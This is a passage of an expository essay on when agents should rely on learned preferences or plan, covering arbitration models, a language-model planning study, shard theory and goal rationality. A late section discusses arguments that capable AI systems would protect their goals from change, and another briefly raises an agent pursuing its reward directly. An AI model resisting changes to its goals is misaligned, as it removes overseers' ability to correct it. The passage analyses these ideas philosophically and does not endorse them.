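The number of possible plans grows too quickly for any agent to compare them all. Yudkowsky accepts that his decision rule is not a practical way to compute choices, and notes that a human planner can immediately discard every plan that begins with shooting oneself in the foot. AlphaGo Zero is similarly selective, spending most of its time on moves its network already favours. In training, it ran only 1,600 simulations for each move.

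A selective planner may miss the best option, but planning is still worthwhile if it improves the choice enough to justify the time. The improvement shrinks as planning continues. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move added only 137 points. Under bounded optimality, an agent should therefore limit its planning, even in a game where planning works very well.

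Errors in the agent's model are a more serious problem, because they build up as the agent looks further ahead. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and one wrong step spoils the plan, a 10-step plan is sound about 60% of the time and a 20-step plan about 36%. The evidence above hardly tests this problem, because the rules of chess and Go give a program a perfect model, and the simulated planner in the original space game had the exact rate at which each ship went astray.

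Defenders of planning can reply that an agent doesn't have to follow a plan to the end. A driver who finds a road closed can plan again from there, and an agent with an unreliable model can look fewer steps ahead. A wrong prediction also does no harm unless it changes which option looks best. Cached values have a similar weakness, since an agent learns each one partly from the next and an error in one can spread to the others. But planning again doesn't help if every new plan repeats the same mistake, which is how the simulated bird whose model wrongly predicted food got stuck.

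Planning also needs learned values. Any search that stops before the final outcome has to score the positions where it stops, and AlphaGo Zero uses its network for this. The simulated planner in the space game did the same on a smaller scale, working out where each ship would go but relying on cached values for the aliens. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes this as normal for a planning agent, which can't observe how rewarding an imagined future would be and has to use a learned estimate.

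Planning with a hundred simulations per move raised the weaker chess network's rating by only two points. In the same study, a player that chose moves using only learned estimates of the resulting positions had a rating of 1,078, which suggests that those estimates were too poor to guide a search.

When the estimates are better, search can correct many of their mistakes. A chess network might overrate a move that loses the queen three turns later, but accurately score the position after the loss. Search reaches that later position and uses its low score to lower the estimate for the original move. The Go program AlphaGo Zero also trains its network on the results of its searches, so planning improves the learned values as well as using them.

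Defenders of planning can accept this dependence, because they claim only that an agent should set aside a learned value when it can work out the consequences of its actions. This is easier in chess and Go than in most of life, since every game eventually ends in a result that the rules determine. Someone weighing a slice of cake against their health in ten years has to stop predicting long before then and judge the rest from experience.

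## The case for choosing between habit and planning at each decision

An agent has to stop planning at some point, and sometimes it does best not to plan at all. A person can follow a learned preference when picking a sandwich but has good reason to think through the consequences when picking a surgeon. On the third view, the agent should decide between habit and planning each time it makes a choice. Researchers call this process arbitration and have proposed several rules for it. Many researchers use "habit" loosely to mean choosing by cached value.

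### What a calculation is worth

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a calculation as an action with its own benefit and cost. They called the difference the value of computation:

value of computation = E[ value of the action chosen after calculating ] − value of the action preferred now − cost of the time used

Suppose an agent values its juice lever at 10 and its water lever at 4. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a more careful calculation would value the water lever at 15. In that case it would switch to water and gain 5, so the calculation has an expected benefit of 0.5. If the time it takes is worth 0.2, the agent should do the calculation. If the answer could never exceed 9, the calculation would be pointless, because the agent would choose juice whatever it found.

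Russell and Wefald avoided searching for the best series of calculations by judging each calculation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can miss calculations that are useful only together. An agent that learned only that the juice was worth 7, or only that the water was worth 8, would still press for juice, but it would switch to water if it learned both.

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes several theories of human choice that rest on a similar comparison. But the definition doesn't specify how the agent gets the figure of 10%. The agent has to estimate how useful a calculation will be before doing it, and the later rules differ mainly in how the agent makes that estimate.

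### Using the more certain estimate

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the agent should use whichever method is more certain. It estimates each action's value both ways and keeps track of the uncertainty in each estimate. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition between striatal learning systems*, write out the rule, which in simplified notation is:

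Q = Q(planning) if the planned estimate has the lower variance

Q = Q(cached) otherwise

A cached value is uncertain when the agent has little experience of the action. A planned value is uncertain for the same reason, and also because the planner can't follow every branch of the decision tree. Daw, Niv and Dayan represent the neglected branches by adding noise that doesn't shrink as the agent learns.

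Suppose the variance of a lever's cached value is 36/n after n presses. A planner makes better use of experience, so its variance might be 9/n, plus 1 for the branches it skips. After one press the variances are 36 and 10, so the agent plans. They are equal after 27 presses, and the agent uses the cache from then on.

This pattern matches a result that the psychologist Christopher Adams reported in 1982. Rats with moderate training pressed a lever less once the food it delivered had lost its value, but rats with long training kept pressing.

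The rule saves no time, however, because the agent has to finish planning before it can compare the variances. Keramati and colleagues object that, if animals followed it, their choices would take as long after extensive practice as at the start. But rats new to a maze pause at a fork and look from one arm to the other before choosing, and they do this much less with practice. The rule also ignores how much the agent could gain by planning. An agent might plan carefully before choosing between two levers even when one is so much better that no plausible error could change its choice.

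A later model by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, which Kool and colleagues describe, compares the accuracy of each method's recent predictions. It adds a fixed bias towards the cache to allow for the effort of planning, but it too ignores the size of the possible gain.

### Comparing the value of information with lost time

Under the rule that Keramati and colleagues proposed in 2011, the agent plans to find an action's value only if

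VPI > R̄ × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is the expected improvement in a choice from learning an option's true value before choosing. R̄ is the average reward the agent collects per unit of time, and τ is the time that planning takes, so R̄τ is the reward the agent gives up by planning.

Learning the true value x of an action can improve the choice in two ways. An action that looked inferior may turn out to be the best, or the favourite may turn out to be worse than the runner-up. The gain is therefore

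G = x − Q(best), if the action is not the favourite and x is above Q(best)

G = Q(second) − x, if the action is the favourite and x is below Q(second)

G = 0 otherwise

The agent doesn't know x, but in this model its cache holds a probability distribution for each action's value instead of a single number. It can therefore calculate the VPI, which is the average of G over all the values x might have.

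Suppose the cached values of juice and water have means of 10 and 4, with normally distributed uncertainty. The agent earns 2 per second and needs a tenth of a second to plan, so planning costs 0.2. The value of perfect information about the water lever is

VPI = σ φ(6/σ) − 6 [ 1 − Φ(6/σ) ]

where σ is the standard deviation, 6 is the gap between the means, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. If σ is 6, there is a 16% chance that water is really worth more than 10. The VPI is 6 × 0.242 − 6 × 0.159, or about 0.50, so the agent plans. If σ is 2, the chance is about 0.1% and the VPI is only about 0.001, so the agent presses for juice without planning. The switch comes at a standard deviation of about 4.6.

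The decision to plan depends on how close the options are in value as well as how uncertain those values are. If both levers had a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 would give a VPI of 0.80, and the agent would plan. This fits an experiment in which rats could press one lever for food pellets and another for an equally attractive sugar solution. Even after extensive training, the rats turned away from whichever outcome the experimenters had paired with illness.

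The uncertainty rule can also explain that result, but the two models make different predictions about levers whose outcomes differ greatly in value. Keramati and colleagues predict that well-trained animals will eventually stop planning when choosing between such levers. They say the model of Daw, Niv and Dayan predicts that the animals will keep planning. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

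Their rule also implies that choices get faster with practice, and that extra options slow down beginners but not experts. Experiments have found both effects. But in the model each extra option adds the same delay, whereas people's reaction times grow with the logarithm of the number of options.

### When a confident cache is wrong

The agent in this model computes the VPI entirely from cached means and variances. This is quick because they are already stored, but information available only to the planner can't affect the decision to plan. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 and the agent learns that the juice has spoiled. Brief planning would lead it to choose the water lever. But the cached values are still 10 and 4, so the VPI is still about 0.001 and the agent presses for juice without planning.

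After enough bad experiences, the agent starts planning again. If each worthless drink moves the cached value a tenth of the way towards 0, and the standard deviation and the reward forgone by planning stay the same, the VPI rises above 0.2 after six presses. The agent then plans and switches to water, whereas an agent with only a cache would need nine presses to switch. The falling average reward could make the agent plan a little sooner, because it would lose less reward during the time spent planning.

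The same delay appears in Keramati and colleagues' simulation of the rat experiments. Agents earned a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, until the researchers changed the food's value to −1. Agents trained for 40 trials were still planning at that point and immediately stopped favouring the lever. Those trained for 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, so they kept favouring it. No food arrived during the test, so the gap between their cached values slowly narrowed and their average reward fell until they resumed planning.

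Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain how a spoken warning could shift an agent from habit to planning, although people do sometimes override a habit when told that things have changed. The uncertainty rule accounts for this slightly better, because news that makes the planner more certain can lead the agent to choose planning over habit. An agent needs some signal from outside the cache to detect that a stored value is wrong before it leads to a bad outcome.

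The rule can also call for planning when planning does not help. It assumes the planner's estimates are correct, but in a completely new task they may be no better than the cached values. The agent's uncertainty is highest then, so it spends time planning with a model it has not yet learned, when it would do better to try something. Keramati and colleagues reply that a planner learns quickly, and that in real life an agent can usually learn something about a new place by looking around.

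### Stakes and mental effort

Planning takes mental effort as well as time. In one experiment that Kool and colleagues review, people played the original space game, in which planning earns little or nothing extra. On rounds when they also had to hold two numbers in memory, their choices showed virtually no planning. In other experiments, people avoided mentally demanding tasks when they could, but were more willing to do them for higher pay.

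Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, proposed that people weigh this effort against what planning earns in the task at hand. In simplified form, a person plans when

stakes × (average reward from planning − average reward from the cache) > cost of effort

If planning earns 0.1 more per round and the effort is as bad as losing 0.3, planning isn't worthwhile at normal stakes, but it is when every reward is five times as large. If planning earns nothing extra, raising the stakes doesn't make it worthwhile.

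The researchers tested this with both versions of the space game, telling participants at the start of each round whether its rewards would be normal or five times as large. In the new version, where planning earns more reward, people planned more when the stakes were high. In the original version, higher stakes made no detectable difference. If people simply thought harder when more money was involved, they should have planned more in both versions.

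In their 2018 review, Kool and colleagues argue that a rule using the value of information can't readily explain these results, because higher stakes don't make cached values more uncertain. That seems too strong. With a standard deviation of 4, the two levers give a VPI of 0.12, below the 0.2 needed to justify planning. If the agent multiplies its cached values by five for one round, the VPI rises to 0.59 and it plans.

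The original game is harder for Keramati's rule to explain. The rule assumes that planning reveals the true values of actions, so higher stakes should have increased planning there too. People seem to have been sensitive to how much planning helped in the game they were playing, which an agent can't infer from the spread of its cached values.

A lasting rise in rewards has a different effect under Keramati's rule, because it increases R̄ and therefore the reward lost while thinking. Boedecker and colleagues use simulations to test whether a bias of this kind towards cached values could explain why promising people large rewards sometimes makes them worse at creative tasks.

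People also appear to learn, from experience, when planning is useful. *When models matter* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants started most rounds of a game from the same position as the round before, while others switched positions more often. Frequent switching favours planning for the same reason that the two pairs of ships do in the new space game. In a later test, the second group planned more than the first.

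### Options from memory, choices from planning

Each rule so far picks one method to supply an action's value, but an agent can also use both in a single decision, with cached values suggesting a few options and planning choosing between them. Morris, Phillips and colleagues argue in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that people do this because many everyday choices, such as what to cook, have too many possibilities to consider one by one.

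They first simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up an action's cached value took no time, working out its value in the present situation took 1 unit, and performing it took 25. An agent that evaluated every action had time for one perfect choice. An agent that relied on cached values could make 41 choices, and one that evaluated its five most promising options could make 34 choices that were better than the cached ones.

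When the cached values matched present values perfectly, planning had no benefit. When the correlation between them was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the agent earned most by evaluating between 2 and 12 options. Evaluating every option was nearly as good when there were only 20 options and acting took a long time, as with an important decision between a few alternatives.

The researchers then ran nine experiments with 3,972 people. In one, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They chose a dinner, listed every dish that had come to mind, and rated each dish for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the restrictions. General liking strongly predicted which dishes came to mind, while suitability had a weaker effect. The pattern reversed for the final choice, where 85% of the chosen dishes scored above the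 midpoint for suitability and general liking had no significant influence.

Other experiments used a task in which past value was irrelevant. Participants first learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months that had been worth more points were more likely to come to mind, even though the researchers had stressed that the points no longer mattered. The effect was small. In the first experiment, each extra point raised the odds by about 3%. Once a month had come to mind, its old points did not detectably influence whether the person chose it.

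People's preferences affected what came to mind even when they were looking for the opposite of what they preferred. When asked which dinner they would least want, participants often thought of dishes they liked. They did this over six times as often as participants choosing the dinner they most wanted thought of dishes they disliked. A similar experiment with months gave a weaker result that the researchers call preliminary. They also found no separate effect of past value when the months had taken points away instead of earning them. All nine experiments relied on people's memory of what they had considered.

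Letting cached preferences determine which options come to mind saves a great deal of work, but it makes the influence of outdated preferences harder to see. An agent can plan perfectly among the options it considers and still miss the best one because its cached preferences left it out. Choosing between habit and planning at the moment of decision can't correct this, because the options have already been narrowed.

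### Planning part of the way

The agent at the door combined the two methods differently, by planning one step and taking the remaining values from its cache. Keramati and colleagues used the same combination in their 2011 simulations, but planned three steps ahead. In a 2016 paper, Keramati, Smittenaar, Dolan and Dayan described a spectrum from habit to planning, with limited-depth planning in between.

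Discounting makes errors in cached values matter less when the planner looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 10 in a cached value changes today's estimate by about 7.3 if the value applies three steps from now, and by about 3.5 if it applies ten steps from now. But looking ten steps ahead takes far more computation. An agent can decide how far to look the same way it decides whether to plan at all, by judging whether one more step is likely enough to change its choice.

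### Training a language model to decide when to plan

Language models that act in games or on computers can also either write out a plan before acting or simply act. ReAct, a common method, has the model reason in writing before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better if it plans only some of the time.

The alternative to planning here is to continue with the plan the model already has. The benefit of a new plan, which the researchers call the planning advantage, is

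A = E[ V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan) ]

where c is everything the model has in view, including its recent history, and V is the reward it can expect from there. The average covers the different plans the model might write. Replanning is worthwhile when A exceeds the total cost:

C = C(tokens) + C(latency) + C(noise)

C(tokens) is the penalty for computation, which grows with the length of the plan. C(latency) is the penalty for delay, which was zero in these experiments because the games waited for the model to move. C(noise) is the harm from changing course too often, which grows the more often the model plans and shrinks as the plans get better. The formula describes what training should teach the model to balance, though the model never calculates any of these quantities.

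The researchers first tested the language model Llama-3.3-70B without further training. It played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and a game about finding a route through a partly visible network. In both games, it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In Crafter, it scored 0.343 without planning, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step also took nearly 70 times as much text as never planning. In the route-finding game, the model doubled back most often when it planned constantly, which supports the idea that frequent replanning makes behaviour unstable.

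A moderate planning interval wasn't always best. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the route-finding game when it planned rarely or not at all, perhaps because the game was too easy for it to need a plan. In a set of text adventures, planning helped it only modestly, and the results were noisy.

Simply telling a model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work. It often planned at every step or never planned. The models in these tests are now old, so the failure may not apply to current models.

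The researchers therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter model to choose when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on Crafter. By the end it scored 0.387, compared with the larger model's best score of 0.379, and produced 85% less text. However, the larger model had no training on the game, so the comparison doesn't show that learning when to plan makes up for a smaller network.

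A fairer comparison is with a copy of the small model that was trained the same way but without plans, which scored 0.298. Even this gap may not come entirely from choosing when to plan, because the planning agent also had the larger model's plans to learn from. Paglieri and colleagues didn't train an agent to plan at a fixed interval, which would have separated the benefit of planning from the benefit of good timing.

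Without first imitating the games, a model that could choose when to plan scored 0.210 after reinforcement learning, below the 0.274 of one that never planned. Early attempts to penalise frequent planning often led agents to stop planning altogether, so the researchers removed the penalties from the main training. Even the best agent timed its planning imperfectly. According to another language model that judged its games, it completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had good reason to replace another 41%.

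### The cost of deciding whether to plan

Choosing between habit and planning itself requires calculation. An agent that must work out whether planning is worthwhile might first have to work out whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on indefinitely. Kool and colleagues raise this objection against rules that use the value of information, which they regard as too demanding to compute at every choice.

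Keramati and colleagues reply that their agent needs only a short formula and already has the numbers to put into it. The agent does the heavier work of updating its means and variances after acting, which doesn't delay the choice. But an agent that cached only single numbers would avoid that work.

Checking whether to plan can be worthwhile even if the check itself takes effort. Suppose the effort of planning subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each choice, and planning adds 0.5 to the reward for one choice in ten. An agent that always plans loses 0.15 per choice on average, compared with one that never plans. An agent with a perfect check would plan only when it helps, and would gain 0.03 per choice before subtracting the effort of checking. The check is therefore worth making if it subtracts 0.01 per choice, but not if it subtracts 0.04.

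Kool and colleagues suggest a way to stop the regress that takes less computation. The agent could learn how much reward each method usually brings in a given task, subtract the effort it takes, and use whichever method has done better. Paglieri and colleagues' agent learned to do something similar in training, since it decides whether to plan simply by how it begins its response.

In these proposals, an agent uses a learned preference to decide whether to plan. This makes the decision fast, but the preference, like any other, can become outdated. An agent that has learned in a stable environment that planning rarely helps may fail to plan when the environment changes.

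### Whether habit and planning are separate

Most of these rules treat habit and planning as two systems competing for control. Critics object that the systems may not be distinct. The coin experiment by Gillan and colleagues, for instance, suggests that some apparent habits are actually weak planning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that other apparent habits are habits of thought. An old preference brings an option to mind, and the person then plans using whatever options have come to mind. An observer who sees the familiar action can't easily tell this from a choice made without planning.

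Planning can also change the cached values. Kool and colleagues discuss Dyna, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna agent uses its model of the world to simulate experiences, then updates its cached values from them. Some of what the agent later looks up therefore came from planning, as with AlphaGo Zero's network.

This objection is a problem for the uncertainty rule, which needs two separate estimates to compare. It is less of a problem for Russell and Wefald's approach, because the value of computation applies to any further calculation, whether that means considering one more option or looking one more step ahead. The agent only has to decide whether to keep calculating, rather than which of two systems to use.

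An observer may struggle to tell how much an agent is planning. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised their agents for writing plans, the agents wrote fewer and shorter ones but scored about the same. The researchers suggest that, with enough training, the network had absorbed some of the planning it once wrote out.

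## The view that learned preferences are the agent's values

On the first three views, the worth of a learned preference depends on something else, such as juice, treasure or games won. On the fourth view, some learned preferences don't need that kind of support. The agent makes predictions in order to get what such a preference favours, rather than using the preference to predict what will turn out well.

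### From reflex to plan

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a detailed version of this idea, called shard theory, in 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come back more readily in similar situations.

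Pope and Turner assume that most of the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, that the brain learns a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will experience next and correcting its errors, and that a crude, inborn reward system strengthens whatever thoughts came before a reward. They conclude that genes can't directly make anyone value friendship or fear death, because each brain learns these concepts for itself and stores them in its own way. Genes can supply only simple rewards, such as one for tasting sugar when hungry.

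Critics point out that genes affect even political attitudes. Turner replies that genes can change how parts of the brain learn without specifying what they learn.

The main example in the theory is a baby who comes to like juice. She happens to sip from a pouch within reach. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens a reflex to reach for any pouch she sees, but she does nothing about a pouch behind her. Once she has a rough model of the room, she may happen to turn round, see the pouch and grab it. The reward now strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. Later she learns to predict what different movements would do and to choose one that will bring a pouch into view. Reward strengthens this planning too, because it gets her the juice she already liked.

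By then she has other shards, including one for being near friendly adults. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding for plans. The juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans she predicts will lead to juice, and the other shard does the same for plans that lead to company. She learns to settle on one plan, because turning back and forth gets her neither. The bidding is a metaphor, since Pope and Turner think most shards are no more like agents than a thermostat.

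On this account, the baby comes to want juice itself, rather than the reward it triggers. Her brain strengthened thoughts about pouches because those thoughts led to the reward. It could not strengthen thoughts about her own reward system, because she had no such thoughts. Suppose that, as an adult, she could have a wire implanted to stimulate the circuit that responds to sugar. She predicts that she would drink less juice afterwards, so her juice shard makes her less inclined to have the operation. Pope and Turner accept that people can also come to value pleasant experiences for their own sake.

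Reward plays a different role in shard theory than in Q-learning. A cached value in Q-learning predicts reward, so it is wrong if the reward doesn't come. In shard theory, reward causes a preference, but the preference isn't about reward. If the woman's sugar circuit stopped working, her wish for juice might fade, but the wish would not have been a false prediction.

Pope and Turner also use shard theory to explain why people's values seem to change with the situation. Many people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but wouldn't donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people were mostly rewarded for helping children who were in front of them, so the preference to help is strongest in that situation. This is plausible, but they devised the explanation to fit behaviour that was already familiar. They call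 their story about the baby speculative, and they mention an experiment with pigeons that seems to conflict with their explanation of why people persist with failing projects.

### Values in the way an agent divides its options

Old preferences can also survive in the questions people ask themselves. For example, a woman who grew up following Jewish dietary law, which forbids mixing meat and dairy, might become an atheist and stop believing the rule matters. But if she still starts planning dinner by asking whether to have meat or dairy, she may choose a different meal from someone who starts by asking whether to have something spicy. Some philosophers would say she only has an outdated way of thinking. On another view, she still partly values what the rule protected, because how an agent divides the world into states and options is part of what it values.

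For a simple robot, the division only reflects goals that its designer has already chosen. The designer can score each possible division by

value of a division = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

The best way to divide up a hedge maze depends on the robot's goal. A robot that trims the hedges has to track their height, while one that only has to find the exit can use a floor plan.

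People's divisions have other sources as well. In a 2018 study, Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked French and German speakers to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Memories are also slow to change, so old values could linger in the way a person divides up choices, though the language study doesn't test this.

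If these divisions are part of what people value, a person can resolve a conflict between old and new values by changing either. Suppose a man cares about birds but chooses windows by the number of panes, although the coating matters far more to birds. On the usual view, he has made a mistake and should ask about coatings. On the alternative view, he is ambivalent and could also become consistent by caring less about birds. The alternative seems wrong if he would be grateful to anyone who told him about coatings. It is more convincing for a man who picked up the habit of asking about coatings from a brother who loves birds, and who takes that habit as a reason to care about birds himself.

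Morris and colleagues found that old preferences affect which options come to mind. This finding fits either view, because it does not show whether the person still values what those preferences favour.

### Intentions and resolutions

Philosophers also defend sticking to plans made deliberately. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that an intention, unlike even a strong desire, settles what a person will do. Someone who has decided to spend August in Lisbon can book flights, arrange to meet friends there and stop comparing cities. If they reconsidered whenever they saw an advertisement for somewhere else, they would waste time and nobody could rely on their plans. People with limited time therefore do well to be reluctant to reconsider, and keeping to a plan can be rational even when reconsidering would have led to something better.

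In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton applies a similar argument to resolutions, which are intentions people form partly to withstand temptations they expect. Suppose someone resolves to run every morning, but at six o'clock the bed is warm and running no longer seems worthwhile. Holton argues that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so the runner has reason not to reconsider while in bed. The runner can still remember the reasons for the resolution without deciding again whether they are good enough. A torn ligament would be a reason to reconsider, because the resolution was never meant to overcome an injury.

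Some persistence is also unavoidable. *Rational Delay* points out that finite agents always take time to respond fully to new reasons. Someone who has just heard that their hotel in Lisbon has closed may briefly go on intending to stay there, and this isn't irrational.

People form intentions and resolutions by deciding, whereas learned preferences come from experience. Bratman's argument also depends largely on how well stable intentions serve a person's other ends. If someone's habit of running began without any decision, it doesn't have the authority of a resolution, although it may still be worth keeping.

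### Taking up music for status

An agent that keeps a learned preference is making a mistake if the preference is an out-of-date estimate, but it may be showing a form of loyalty if the preference is a value. The same preference can also change from an estimate into a value, or the reverse.

Suppose a teenager takes up the guitar to be admired. She expects a 60% chance of admiration worth 10, and the time and effort of practising subtract 4. The value of playing is

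P(admiration) × 10 + enjoyment − 4

At first she doesn't enjoy playing, so the total is 6 − 4, or 2. Ten years later, her friends have lost interest in guitarists and the chance of admiration has fallen to 10%. But she now loves playing, and her enjoyment is worth 5. The total is 1 + 5 − 4, still 2, so she has good reason to continue. Without the enjoyment, the total would be −3. If she then kept playing because she hadn't noticed her friends' indifference, she would be making the same kind of mistake as the agent that keeps pressing for spoiled juice.

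An observer who sees her continue to play after the admiration has gone can't tell which of these has happened. A better test is to tell her that her friends no longer admire her playing. If playing is only a means to admiration, she should lose interest once she understands this. If she loves music, the news may disappoint her without giving her a reason to stop.

A habit could also continue after she hears the news, so it helps to see what she does when her guitar breaks. If seeing the guitar triggered a habit, she may stop playing. If she loves music, she will look for another guitar or perhaps learn the piano. She can also ask herself whether she would play if nobody could ever hear her, although people don't always answer such questions accurately.

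Her teenage self might say that she has wasted ten years on something that no longer impresses anyone. That criticism uses a standard she has given up. By her present standard she has made no mistake, because her values changed, not just her estimate of how to get admiration. Her love of music can still conflict with other things she cares about. If loud practice is damaging her hearing, loving music doesn't require her to ignore that.

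According to shard theory, the change could begin when admiration strengthens her thoughts about playing the guitar. She may then come to seek music itself, as the baby came to seek juice. But Pope and Turner count any contextual influence on decisions as a value, including a craving for doughnuts, and they recognise that people may want to lose some of these, such as a fear of spiders. Loyalty therefore makes sense only for preferences that a person wants to keep after thinking about them, not for every preference that steers her choices.

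### Objections to shard theory

Critics of shard theory say it is too imprecise to test. It has no mathematical definition of a shard, and it doesn't specify which neurons form a shard or whether those neurons can later join another. It also gives no rule for how fast a shard weakens once the rewards stop. If the guitarist's preference disappeared soon after the admiration did, it would behave much like a cached value. Pope and Turner also don't explain how something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself, which is probably how she came to enjoy playing.

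Some supporters reply that neuroscientists already have a similar theory about the lamprey, a fish, in which brain regions compete to control behaviour and the strongest signal wins. This makes the idea of bidding more plausible, but it doesn't explain how people acquire values, because it only concerns how an animal chooses between behaviours.

The theory also barely addresses explicit goals and deliberate control. A dieter may reach for a colleague's juice and then stop, because they remember the diet or realise that the colleague would be upset. People can direct their attention towards a goal, and learn many of their goals from teaching and imitation rather than from their own rewards. Pope and Turner acknowledge that they leave out imitation, culture and the way people revise their values through moral reflection.

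A defender can answer that self-control is another shard, which developed because careful plans often led to reward. That could be true, but it strengthens the first objection. If every influence on a decision is called a shard, including the ability to overrule other shards, it is hard to see what observation would count against the theory.

Another objection is that an intelligent agent might work out how its reward system operates and start to pursue reward directly. Understanding reward isn't enough to make an agent want it, since the woman who refuses the wire understands it too. But her preference for juice formed before she knew anything about reward circuits. An agent that understood its reward system from the start would think about reward while it was learning, and the reward could strengthen those thoughts as well.

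### Whether reflection leads to a single goal

Even if people begin with many contextual preferences, these may not survive careful thought. A preference that involves planning can influence which situations a person gets into, as when someone who wants to be healthy avoids the sweets aisle, while a preference triggered only by seeing sweets cannot. Over time, the preferences that involve planning could weaken the others until one goal controls all of the person's behavior. Inconsistent preferences also interfere with each other, so a reflective agent has a reason to remove the conflicts.

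But removing conflicts doesn't require a single goal. Suppose someone values an hour of music as much as two hours with friends, and always makes the same trade between them. Their choices are consistent, although they care about both. Reflection has removed the effect of context, so they no longer value music more just because a guitar is in the room. Losing that effect is a problem for shard theory as a description of highly reflective agents, but such agents could still have several learned values.

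It also isn't obvious that rational people must make all their preferences consistent. The philosopher Brian Kim notes that people often construct preferences when they face a decision, rather than consulting a complete existing set. He starts by requiring only that a person's attitudes be consistent relative to the goal they are pursuing. The guitarist could meet this requirement while planning a concert without having decided how many concerts would be worth a friendship. Kim later gives wider consistency a role, so his argument doesn't show that it is unimportant. Addiction also shows that people, at least, don't always act on the preferences they use to plan.

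### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

If a learned preference is a value, the agent seems to have a reason to protect it from change. Writers on AI often argue that a highly capable system would protect its goals because it would be less likely to achieve a goal it had stopped pursuing. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it, but deny that abandoning the goal is irrational.

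Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Means-rationality requires an agent to serve the goals it has. Before the agent gives up a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve the goal by abandoning it. Afterward, any failure concerns a goal it no longer has. They conclude that, in giving up a goal, the agent at no time fails to take a required means to its own goal.

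Critics reply with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critics argue that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall and knowingly rejects something she needs to get one. In their view, it doesn't matter that she will have stopped caring by the time the wall is left unfinished. Southan and colleagues answer that this reasoning works for ordinary means, such as paint, but not when the means is the goal itself.

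The two sides disagree about which goal should judge the future. Let V₀ be the agent's goal now, Vₜ the goal it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world then. An agent could judge its options by either of these sums:

Σ V₀(sₜ), which uses its present goal throughout

Σ Vₜ(sₜ), which uses whatever goal it has at each time

By the first sum, Marian should press the button. By the second, an unfinished wall doesn't count against her once she has lost the goal. But an agent that tried to maximise the second sum would have a reason to adopt very easy goals, such as wanting walls to stay as they are. Southan and colleagues claim only that means-rationality doesn't forbid abandoning a goal. They don't recommend maximising either sum or predict that agents will abandon their goals.

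The answer seems to depend on whether the agent wants the outcome even if they later stop caring about it. Someone who wants cake tomorrow usually wants it only if they still feel like it then, so they are no worse off if the desire goes away. Marian may want the wall to be blue even if she stops caring. If so, the critics seem right that she should press the button.

Other work on rationality over time casts doubt on the argument from timing. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's claim that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum uses the example of baking a cake, which leaves time for other things. A baker who keeps taking one more short break may never finish, even though no single break ruins the cake. If Tenenbaum is right, finding no irrational moment in Marian's two days would not prove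 that she was rational. Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, argues that people can be irrational about an intention before they start to act on it. If so, Marian could be irrational before she picks up a brush. Neither argument was a reply to Southan and colleagues.

A person may have good reasons to keep a goal even if abandoning it is consistent with means-rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that what a person ought to do can differ from what would be coherent for them to do. A father who stopped caring about his children could pursue his remaining goals consistently, but he would still have had reason to go on caring about them.

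## How learned preferences go out of date

The disagreement between the four views is partly factual. If learned preferences rarely fail when circumstances change, an agent can usually act on them. If they often fail but the agent can tell when, it can rely on them until something looks wrong. If immediate reward is a poor guide to later outcomes, a preference can mislead an agent even in the circumstances that produced it. In experiments with rats, people and artificial agents, learned preferences fail at quite different rates.

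### Five causes

A commuter always takes the number 12 bus to work because it stops at a good bakery. Her preference for that bus could stop fitting her circumstances in five ways:

- The outcome loses its worth. The bakery gets a new owner and the bread is no longer good.
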